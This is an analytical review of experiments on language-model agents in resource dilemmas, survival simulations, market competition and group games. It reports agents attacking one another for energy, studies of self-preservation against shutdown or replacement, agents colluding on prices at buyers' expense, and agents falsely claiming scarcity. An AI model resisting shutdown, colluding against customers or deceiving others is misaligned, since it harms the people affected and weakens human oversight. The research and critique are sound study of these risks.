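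It can't be the whole explanation. In the fishery tests, one of the two GPT-4 versions predicted next month's stock correctly every time and found the limit in at least 98% of questions. But when asked only to choose a catch, it stayed within the limit just 16% of the time. Llama-3-70B found the limit in 100% of questions on one test and 76% on the other, but chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time. Llama's case is less clear, because it predicted next month's stock correctly only 16% of the time. It could apparently calculate the limit when asked, but not predict how a given catch would affect the stock.

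Changing the story also had a large effect. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents must spend effort removing it. The mathematics is equivalent, but most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house liveable for all twelve months. If poor calculation had been the only reason they emptied the lake, they should have failed here too. Curvo and colleagues suggest the difference comes from loss aversion, a greater willingness to act to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The models may also have drawn on familiar text about sharing chores, since they discussed a rota for the rubbish but never for the fish.

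The prompt asked the agents to maximise long-run income. Emptying the lake in month one is a terrible way to do this, but it doesn't show that the agents were indifferent to the future. An agent that knows the limit may still take 20 tons because it expects the others to, and before the first conversation it has no evidence against this. Or it may not work out the limit unless a question or hint brings it up. This second explanation fits the stronger 2024 models best, as they could calculate the limit on request and usually fished sustainably once the answer was in their prompt.

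Information alone may not lead agents to conserve a shared resource. Bhandary and colleagues found that agents preserved 57% of a plentiful biosphere when told how much remained, compared with 73% when they were not told. The agents treated the information as a reason to relax, and their false belief that they could restore the biosphere may have contributed.

Researchers could test directly why an agent overfishes. They could guarantee that the other four fishermen will take 10 tons each, ask the agent to predict next month's stock for several possible catches, and then let it choose its own catch. An agent that predicts correctly and still empties the lake would be disregarding the future, because neither a wrong prediction nor an expectation that the others will overfish could explain its choice.

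## Agents that must find energy to keep running

In most of the experiments below, an agent uses energy just by staying in the world, and it can no longer take part once its energy runs out. In GovSim, by contrast, a fisherman who catches nothing this month can still fish next month.

This weakens the case for restraint. In GovSim's lake, if the others keep to the limit, a ton that a fisherman leaves behind is worth two tons to him next month. Suppose he has only a probability $s$ of lasting until then. The ton is now worth $2s$ on average, so leaving it pays only if

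$$2s > 1$$

which means that he must be more likely than not to survive. A starving fisherman who knows the limit exactly may still do best to exceed it, so overuse is weaker evidence of short-sightedness here than it was in GovSim.

### Sugarscape with language models

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, point to an experiment that two of them published in 2025. It put agents into a version of Sugarscape to see whether they would try to survive if nobody told them to. The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The system prompt lists the rules and gives no goal:

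- Moving costs 2 energy, staying put costs 1 and sending a message costs 1.
- Reaching an energy source gives 50 energy and uses up the source.
- Reproducing takes 150 energy and is possible only while there are fewer than 60 agents.
- An agent whose energy falls below zero dies.
- An agent can give energy to another agent in sight, or kill it and take its energy.

One source pays for 25 moves, and a child costs as much as three sources provide.

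At each step, the prompt includes the agent's energy, age and descendants, nearby energy sources and agents, messages from neighbours and the agent's recent notes. The model summarises the situation and describes its "thoughts and feelings". It then chooses one main action (move, stay or reproduce) and can add a gift, an attack, a message and a note. An attack therefore doesn't use up the agent's turn, and the prompt lists no energy loss for the attacker.

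When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, the attack rate was 83.3% for GPT-4o, 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One attacker sent a message saying that low energy had forced it to attack and that there were no hard feelings. In many other trials, the agents looked for energy together until they all died.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash began to attack. These rates are multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials. If there were six trials per condition, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

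In a separate test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Nearly all the models succeeded every time when the path was safe. The researchers then put poison in the way and warned that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". The success rate fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini models. Near the poison, GPT-4o made about 11 moves that didn't lead north, compared with about one for GPT-4.1.

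The two tests don't point to a single trait. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a high attack rate but walked into the poison every time. Some agents may also have turned back because they expected to die before reaching the treasure, in which case continuing would have failed the task too.

In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues built another Sugarscape with GPT-4o-mini and saw much less fighting. Agents attacked in about 1.2% of the 376,419 cases where they stood next to another agent, even though the prompt stated that genetic difference makes agents more aggressive. Attacks made up 4–5% of decisions when sugar was scarce and 2–3% when it was plentiful.

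The rules may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. In Moroni and colleagues' version, an attack uses up the turn, and the attacker can lose and die. The measures probably differ as well. Agents attacked at 1.2% of opportunities, which came to 4,521 attacks, or about 33 per run if they came from all 135 runs. Most of these runs would probably count as violent if a single attack were enough.

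### The Energy Society: thinking costs energy

In *The Energy Society* (July 2026), agents pay for all the text they generate, including their private reasoning. One call to the model costs

$$C = k \cdot T \cdot S^{\alpha}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), $S$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $k = 0.015$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The price per token therefore rises with the square root of the model's size. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 energy and a model of size 9 about 45.

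Five agents, each on a different small open model, live for 30 days. Every day they recommend actions to one another, and then each privately chooses one of three:

- **Attempt a job.** Each job is an exam question worth 200, 500 or 800 energy, depending on its difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward.
- **Donate** energy to another agent.
- **Idle**, at a cost of 10 energy.

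An agent with no energy shuts down until someone donates to it. The prompt always makes staying active the primary motivation. The competitive condition adds the goal of maximising the agent's own energy, and the cooperative condition adds the goal of maximising the total energy of all the agents.

| Model | Days active, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
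|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated in the competitive condition. In the cooperative condition, the two larger models received 59 donations over five runs, and no other agent received more than three. Gemma, which donated the most, shut down at least once in two of the five runs.

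The donations were inefficient, because the larger models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units of energy from jobs for each unit they spent. The group's total active time, summed from the columns, rose only from about 109 to 112 agent-days, out of a possible 150. The three small models earned more than they spent when they competed, but under cooperation every agent spent more than it earned on average. The group therefore seems to have ended with less energy when its agents tried to maximise the group's energy than when they looked after themselves.

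When the researchers made the price per token the same for every model, no agent ran out of energy and none donated any in either condition. The agents evidently donated to revive one another, not to even out their wealth.

Talking also uses energy here, which it didn't in GovSim. Without the daily recommendations, competitive agents picked the same job more often (21 times per run instead of about 13), but they lasted longer. Qwen3.5-9B stayed active for almost 16 days instead of 5.

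Even with half as many jobs, the three small models stayed active throughout the competitive runs. In another variant, an agent could use 10 energy and its action for the day to make a job worthless. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only when competing.

The agents' selfishness showed more in their recommendations. Competing agents more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward, and some asked for donations. In Emergence World, a longer simulation in which energy also decays, some agents falsely claim to be short of resources.

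The experiments covered only five models, none above 9 billion parameters, with five runs per condition, so the results may not hold for other models. The two larger models may be wasteful for reasons that have little to do with size.

### The Survival Arena: does moderate pressure help?

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, claims that cooperation peaks at a moderate level of pressure. The title refers to a law in psychology that people perform best under moderate stress. In the paper's Survival Arena, 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, share a grid of 81 cells. Each agent uses up some food every turn and dies when it has none left. On its turn, an agent can gather, move, attack, trade, rest or train.

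Pasichnyk raised the upkeep while holding the food supply constant, and counted completed trades as the measure of cooperation:

| Upkeep per turn | Runs | Completed trades | Trading as a share of actions | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 11 and 12 | 2.8% and 4.4% | 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 3.9% | 60 |
| 5 | 1 | 29 | 8.4% | 60 |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 6.5% | 58 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 9.5% | 20 |

The paper reports 22 runs, but the curve is based on these six. A configuration error left a gap at upkeep 3. The peak comes from a single run, and the other results all lie between 8 and 16 trades.

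Three earlier runs at upkeep 2, with the same number of food and token sites, had 37, 4 and 0 trades. They used an older version of the program, so they aren't exact repeats. Even so, one of these low-pressure runs had more trades than the supposed peak, and the three counts span a wider range than the whole curve does.

The number of trades also depends on how long the agents live. At upkeep 7, agents spent a larger share of their actions on trading than at upkeep 5, but most of them soon died. More of their attempts also failed, so completed trades per 100 actions still peaked at upkeep 5 (6.9, compared with 4.0 at upkeep 7). The claim may be right, but it needs many more runs at each upkeep level.

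Even at upkeep 2, the mildest of these conditions, only three or four of the 16 agents survived, and the agents attacked one another 76 and 85 times. Attacks were more common than trades at every level except the harshest, where the two were equally common.

Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents competed to reproduce and upkeep was low. No agent attacked another. The paper describes the game as a gentler pressure under which all agents survive, but 7 of the 19 died. The grid was also smaller and the agents had new actions, so we can't attribute the lack of attacks to the competition for mates.

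### The energy commons: draining a reserve they need

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) returns to a shared stock that regrows. Four copies of one model each manage a household that both produces and uses electricity. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has 7.25 of its own, which leaves it 2.75 short and the group 11 short. Each agent can draw on the shared reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. The public grid supplies any remaining shortfall at a high price, so no agent ever drops out.

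If the reserve holds $S$ and its capacity is $K$, it regains

$$r S\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

each day. This is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals $rK/4$, and it is zero when the reserve is empty. The capacity starts at 60 kWh and the reserve at 30. In the harshest condition, $r$ is 0.611, so the reserve can regain at most 9.17 kWh a day, 1.83 less than the households want.

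The households could have held the reserve near 30 if each had given up about 0.46 kWh a night. Once the reserve is empty, each is short by the full 2.75 kWh, six times as much.

The three models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, all preserved the reserve when its best daily gain could meet demand. In the harshest condition, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. The agents could not communicate, but they could see the reserve's level and its expected gain. Their prompt also included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you".

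Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why the models failed to preserve it. The models' results resemble those of selfish households that value each round at only 90–92% of the one before. Electricity ten rounds away counts for about 60% of its present value at a rate of 95%, but only about 35% at 90%.

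The comparison can't show that the models discount the future in this way, because it describes only the outcome. The team notes that poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's reserve averaged 10% below its most productive level instead of 46%, but GPT and Grok didn't improve.

### Comparing the four designs

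| Experiment | What is scarce | Can an agent run out? | Goal in the prompt | Cost of harming another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape (2025) | Energy sources | Yes, it dies | None | None listed |
| *The Energy Society* | Energy and jobs | Yes, until someone donates | Stay active, and maximise own or total energy | 10 energy and the day's action |
| Survival Arena | Food | Yes, it dies | None, but the prompt opens by naming a "survival arena" | 1 token and the turn |
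| Energy commons | A shared reserve | No, the grid takes over | Keep its own electricity service going | No such action |

The clearest finding across the experiments is that a sentence in the prompt can affect agents' behavior as much as scarcity does. When their goal was changed, the Energy Society's agents went from never donating to donating until they shut down. GPT-4o attacked far less when the prompt included the word "game". In *Survival Games*, a 2025 experiment on competition for food, DeepSeek's models often hoarded and OpenAI's showed restraint, but prompts written to break their safeguards made even OpenAI's models behave less ethically.

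Agents may also attack more often when attacking uses up none of their resources. The one experiment designed that way had the highest attack rate, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this explanation is only a guess.

Agents often used up their resources even when warned about the future consequences. The households emptied a reserve they could see shrinking, and in the competitive Energy Society, Qwen3.5-9B used about 450 units of energy a day until it shut down.

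### Is it a survival instinct?

The Sugarscape researchers described their results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", though in their conclusion they wrote more cautiously of instinct-like behaviour. The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but it mentions dying, killing and reproducing, lists each agent's descendants and includes a question about the agent's feelings. A model trained on many survival stories could easily respond to such a prompt by continuing the story.

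The researchers partly tested this by replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording. They saw similar behaviour, but they left the rest of the vocabulary in place. They also took GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as evidence that its earlier aggression was genuine and not strategic play. But its aggression would also drop if the model were following whichever story the prompt suggested. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed in the opposite direction.

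The two sides disagree less about imitation than the word "instinct" suggests. The researchers themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They think models have absorbed this reasoning as part of what it means to act sensibly, but they leave open whether the result is a real goal or sophisticated pattern matching.

An agent may also protect itself without any survival instinct. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the incentive to having an objective, since an agent can't pursue one after it shuts down. This fits the Energy Society but explains less about Sugarscape, where the prompt set no objective in the attack test and the treasure task conflicted with survival.

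Zhang and colleagues had 15 models make decisions about their own shutdown, replacement or restriction. They found self-preserving behaviour in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define this behaviour by what the agent does and make no claim about intent. They add that an agent only playing a character with a survival instinct can still do harm if it has tools.

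Other work on self-preservation has the same difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies and concludes that role-playing and instruction-following could still explain their results. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that the test environments make the harmful action look like the rational one.

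*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate self-preservation from ordinary judgement. A model compares two systems on the same performance figures, once as the system facing replacement and once as its possible successor. The model counts as biased only if it favours whichever system it is playing. Researchers could adapt this test to Sugarscape by asking a model whether another starving agent should attack. If the model recommended attacking as often as it attacked when it was the one starving, its attacks would reflect its reading of the rules more than concern for itself.

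Masumori and colleagues suggest that a disposition towards self-maintenance may "already be latent" in language models, and that agents lack a place to act on it. Their OpenLife project gives six agents internet access and a monthly budget, and treats running out of budget as death. The team also removed or reversed default instructions in the underlying software, including a clause against self-preservation. OpenLife can therefore show how agents try to persist when their designers encourage it, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

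## Competition in markets and the spread of selfish strategies

Starving agents compete directly for food or energy. Firms compete through how much they produce and what they charge, and when they hold back from competing, their customers pay more. Competition also acts more slowly across a whole population. If people copy the agents that earn the most, selfish strategies can spread even though no individual agent changes.

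### Two firms and one price

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output sets one price for all of them. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Gemini Pro play it for several rounds. In the two-agent version, agent 1 chooses a quantity $x_1$, agent 2 chooses $x_2$, and agent 1 earns

$$\pi_1 = x_1(15 - x_1 - x_2)$$

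This is the profit of a firm that has no production costs and sells at a price of 15 minus total output. If firm 2 produces 5, firm 1 earns $x_1(10 - x_1)$, which is highest when it also produces 5. The same holds for firm 2, so the equilibrium is for each firm to produce 5. Under perfect competition, the firms would expand until the price fell to their cost of zero. If they colluded, they would choose the output that maximises their joint profit.

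| Outcome | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 112.5 |
| Equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Collusive | 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. For the firms, collusion is a social dilemma. If firm 2 keeps its output at 3.75, firm 1 can raise its own to 5.625 and earn 31.6, which leaves firm 2 with 21.1.

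Both agents began at the equilibrium. In round 2, one cut its output to 4, and the other followed a round later. By round 5, both were producing 3.75, the collusive amount. When the researchers forced one agent to raise its output to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its rival cut back. The agents showed less restraint near the end of the game. In one run, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and chose its most profitable response in the last round.

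The result depends heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the equilibrium. When the prompt covered all the rounds but gave no hint about cooperation, agents changed their output slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

Yao and colleagues' published example of a cooperative prompt comes from their other game, in which a network operator divides a fixed capacity among agents in proportion to their bids. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, then in equilibrium each bids 0.5 and receives half the capacity, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half, but the net gain rises to 0.9. The prompt includes this idea as a "Key Insight for Collaboration" and advises the agent to signal with a low bid, match a low bid and punish exploitation. The agents lowered their bids and approached the best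 joint outcome. But the prompt had given them the strategy, so this is weak evidence that they would have found it themselves.

### Modelling the agents' reasoning

Yao and colleagues describe each agent as if it were maximising

$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \hat{\pi}_{i,j} - \frac{\gamma_i}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_{i,j}$ is agent $i$'s estimate of agent $j$'s profit, $\theta_i$ is the weight it gives to others' profits, and $\gamma_i$ is the weight it gives to keeping everyone's output equal. With $\gamma_1 = 0$, the best output for firm 1 in the two-firm game satisfies

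$$\theta_1 = \frac{15 - 2x_1 - x_2}{x_2}$$

When each firm produces 5 units, $\theta_1$ is 0, and when each produces 3.75, it is 1, meaning that the firm weighs its rival's profit as heavily as its own. In the full model, $\theta$ falls as the last round approaches, when a rival overproduces, and when an agent can see only the group's total output. Yao and colleagues inferred these rules from the agents' written reasoning and choices, and conclude that fairness is central to how the agents think.

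I'm not convinced that $\theta$ measures concern for others. The formula assigns a $\theta$ to almost any output, so a value of 1 only restates that the firm produced 3.75. A selfish firm would produce the same amount if it expected its rival to match its restraint, and it would abandon that restraint in the last round, as the agent did. Games with more than two agents provide better evidence for fairness. These agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its own profit.

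### When cooperation harms the society

Yao and colleagues define the social optimum as the highest total payoff for the players, which doesn't count gains or losses to the other side of the market. When the two firms move from equilibrium to collusion, they gain a combined 6.25 and their buyers lose 21.9. In the network game, the operator's income falls from 1 to 0.2 when both bids drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

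Sellers who hold back in a market create scarcity for buyers, whereas restraint in a fishery leaves more fish for everyone later. A high cooperation score is therefore desirable only if the score includes the effects on everyone touched by the agents' choices.

Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested two firms that could each make two products. One firm made product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each product's price was $100 minus half the total quantity for sale. The firms couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

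In equilibrium, both firms would sell both products and earn about $1,444 each per round. If each sold only the product it makes more cheaply, at the monopoly price of $70, each would earn $1,800. Either firm could then gain another $200 in one round by making 20 units of the other product, but would risk retaliation.

In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and buyers gained about 27% less than in equilibrium. Another pair divided the market even when their costs differed by only $1. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, but only a few cut output enough to harm buyers.

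The prompt included a hint that making none of a product may sometimes be profitable. This could explain why a firm left a market, but it explains less well why the firm stayed out, because the same prompt recommended trying changes of 15 to 20 units, which would have been enough to discover the extra profit. Lin and colleagues infer that the firms feared retaliation. In its notes, one GPT-4.1 firm warned of retaliation, but a Claude 3.7 Sonnet firm favoured returning to a market it had left.

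### What a plain instruction to make a profit produces

In Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, language models ran four competing firms. They were told to maximise long-run profit and given no advice about rivals. The firms set prices, and each unit cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. Each market was run 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The models were the cheapest from their makers, with reasoning at its lowest setting.

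| Model running all four firms | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −15% | 2.62 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its firms' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed. The lost sales hurt both firms and customers.

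These agents colluded tacitly, without any agreement. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both above the price that would have maximized their joint profit. Prices fell over the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini firms lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude firms 18%. Punishment of undercutting, which sustains tacit collusion in theory, therefore explains these markets poorly. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while its rivals stayed at 2.05 would have earned 0.34 instead of 0.20. The high prices probably lasted partly because few firms tried this.

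In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price froze at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half its equilibrium profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Firms captured 92% of the possible gain in markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms, but only 2% in markets with one firm per model. More sellers can also make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents running on a small DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to reach stable collusion with two sellers and 542 with four. With five, they never reached it within 1,000 rounds. But Lee's four Claude firms settled on a high price within 10 to 15 periods, so the number of sellers isn't the only factor.

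Agents that can talk may collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 report by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Letting successful strategies spread

In these markets, the set of agents is fixed. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked which agents would take over if the successful ones multiplied. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing.

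GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote whole strategies in advance instead of choosing each move, with 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into Python programs. This lets people inspect a strategy before using it, and no model has to run during the game.

Selection worked as follows:

1. Twelve players, each with one of the attitudes, play 1,000 rounds against every other player, drawing a strategy at random from their attitude's set for each match.
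2. The program picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random.
4. The process repeats until all twelve players have the same attitude.

With GPT-4o's standard prompt, an aggressive player beat a cooperative one, averaging 2.09 points a round to its opponent's 1.55. But two cooperative players matched against each other averaged 3.00 each, while two aggressive players averaged only 1.81.

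When four players started with each attitude, aggressive players averaged about 2.08 across all their matches and cooperative players 2.47. Aggression took over in just 14% of runs. When eight of the twelve players started aggressive, both types averaged about 1.94, so neither had an advantage, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. Aggressive strategies thus did badly mainly because there were enough cooperators for cooperation to be worthwhile.

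Claude's aggressive strategies did worse, taking over in 4% and 36% of runs. In most conditions, aggressive strategies did better when each move had a 10% chance of flipping. A player then couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate, which made retaliation harder to justify.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When all strategies started with equal shares and no moves flipped by accident, aggressive players took over in 2–27% of runs, always less than their starting share of 33%. When they started as the majority and moves could flip by accident, they took over in 52–77% of runs.

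### Hundreds of agents

Two players can answer each other's defections directly. In a large group, defecting to punish one free-rider hurts everybody. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, therefore tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 in three games of 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** a player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
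- **Collective risk:** if at least half the group contributes, everyone avoids a disaster and receives 2 units.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a regrowing stock with restraint or intensively. If everyone harvests intensively, the stock is gone after one round.

Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and the older Llama 3.1 70B, each wrote 512 strategies with a "collective" attitude and 512 with an "exploitative" one. The researchers then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude. After each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their choices, and the rest copied others, favouring those with high payoffs. A few switched at random.

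The table gives the attitude of the most common choice at the end and how much of the gap between the worst and best possible group payoffs the population captured.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative, 20% | Exploitative, 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative, 52% | Exploitative, 20% |
| Common pool | Collective, 73% | Exploitative, 5% |

This is partly because a contributor to the public good gets back $2/n$ of each unit, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperators are also more likely to be grouped together by chance when groups are small. If half the population is collective, one in 16 groups of 4 is entirely collective, and its members do well and attract imitators. For groups of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

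Willis and colleagues think the collective attitude won in the small common-pool groups because cooperation has the largest advantage there over everyone being exploitative. They conclude that selfish outcomes become more likely as the relative benefit of cooperation shrinks. However, when they tripled the public-goods contributions instead of doubling them, fixed mixtures of collective and exploitative agents behaved much as before. Changing the size of the gain within one game therefore seems to matter less than differences in the gain between games.

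Newer models tended to produce worse collective outcomes when their users wanted individual gain. In the common-pool game, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models came close to the worst possible outcome unless most agents were collective. Llama and the small model Mistral 7B did better, but Mistral hardly distinguished between selfish and collective attitudes. Newer models did worse partly because they do what selfish users ask. When all users were collective, only Claude achieved the best common-pool outcome at every group size.

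A revised version of the study used a different copying rule and tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In one variant, groups of 4 captured 57–90% of the possible gain, but groups of 64 still captured only 4–23%. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player games, yet its selfish strategies became the most common choice in the large public-goods and collective-risk groups, which suggests that a model's behavior in pairs is a poor guide to its behavior in large groups.

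### What remains when the prompt is neutral

In the two-player experiments, neutral strategies behaved much like cooperative ones. GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated in 99% of rounds, both with each other and with cooperative strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated in 88% of rounds with each other and 94% with cooperative strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to match human values may have made them cooperative by default, or that the models can't distinguish the two attitudes in this game.

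The 2026 study of large groups did not include a neutral attitude, so its results show what happens when some users explicitly ask for selfishness. We don't know whether neutral agents would resist the same pressure. The choice of synonym also affected the strategies. In the revised common-pool game, strategies written for "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

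Selection can also act on agents that were never told to compete. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) started with 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents whose prompts described them only as assistants for an arithmetic service. The agents never learned how they were paid. When agents went bankrupt, new ones replaced them, with prompts that were altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts.

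When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it instead charged for each token of output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, not because any agent chose to cheat its customers. In a control without selection, accuracy rose to 67%, so the random rewriting of prompts can't explain the fall.

Sellers could also use this kind of selection deliberately. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeatedly improving the guidance given to market agents made their tacit collusion more stable, and that their strategies also worked in markets they had not seen before.

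## Rules, punishment and unequal power

In a large group, an agent that defects to punish a free-rider also harms the agents that cooperated. An institution can punish only the agent that broke the rule, for example with a fine. Some rules work without penalties. The villagers in *Project Sid* paid a tax that nobody enforced, but they gave up little that they needed.

### What a fine changes

The payoff rule in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* makes a convenient example. Four agents share a pool of $120, and each may take up to $30 a month. Agent $i$'s payoff for the month is

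$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{R}{4}$$

where $z_i$ is the amount it takes and $R$ is the amount left once everyone has taken. The remainder then doubles, up to $120.

Suppose the agents agree to take $15 each, the most they can take without shrinking the pool. An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 but loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 0.25. The other three agents lose 0.75 each. The study has no fines, but a fine of 0.50 for every $3 over the limit would turn the agent's net gain into a loss of 0.25.

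| | Payoff of the agent in question | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| All four take $15 | 20 | 20 |
| It takes $30, no fine | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| It takes $30 and pays the fine | 18.75 | 16.25 |

With the fine, even a purely selfish agent does better by keeping to the limit. A fine above 0.25 is enough if no offender escapes it, but it has to exceed 0.50 if half of them do. These figures cover only one month. An agent that expects to stay has a further reason to hold back, because overuse also shrinks next month's pool.

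Some agent has to impose the fine, usually at some loss to itself. Each agent is better off if another does it, so enforcement is itself a social dilemma.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

To see whether agents would pay to enforce cooperation, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a 2006 experiment with people. Seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round:

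1. Every agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or a group that doesn't.
2. It receives 20 tokens and contributes as many as it likes to its group's project. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members.
3. It receives another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, it can spend them on other members. One token adds 1 to a member's payoff as a reward, or takes away 3 as a punishment.

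Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if all seven contribute everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes. A contributed token returns only about 0.23 to its giver, so an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six spent one token to punish it, it would lose 18, more than it had gained, but each punisher would be a token poorer. The agents can't talk to each other, and they can't track an individual offender because the program renumbers them every round. Their prompts give the rules and payoffs but no goal.

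In the table, an agent free-rides in a round if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows are for reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
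| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

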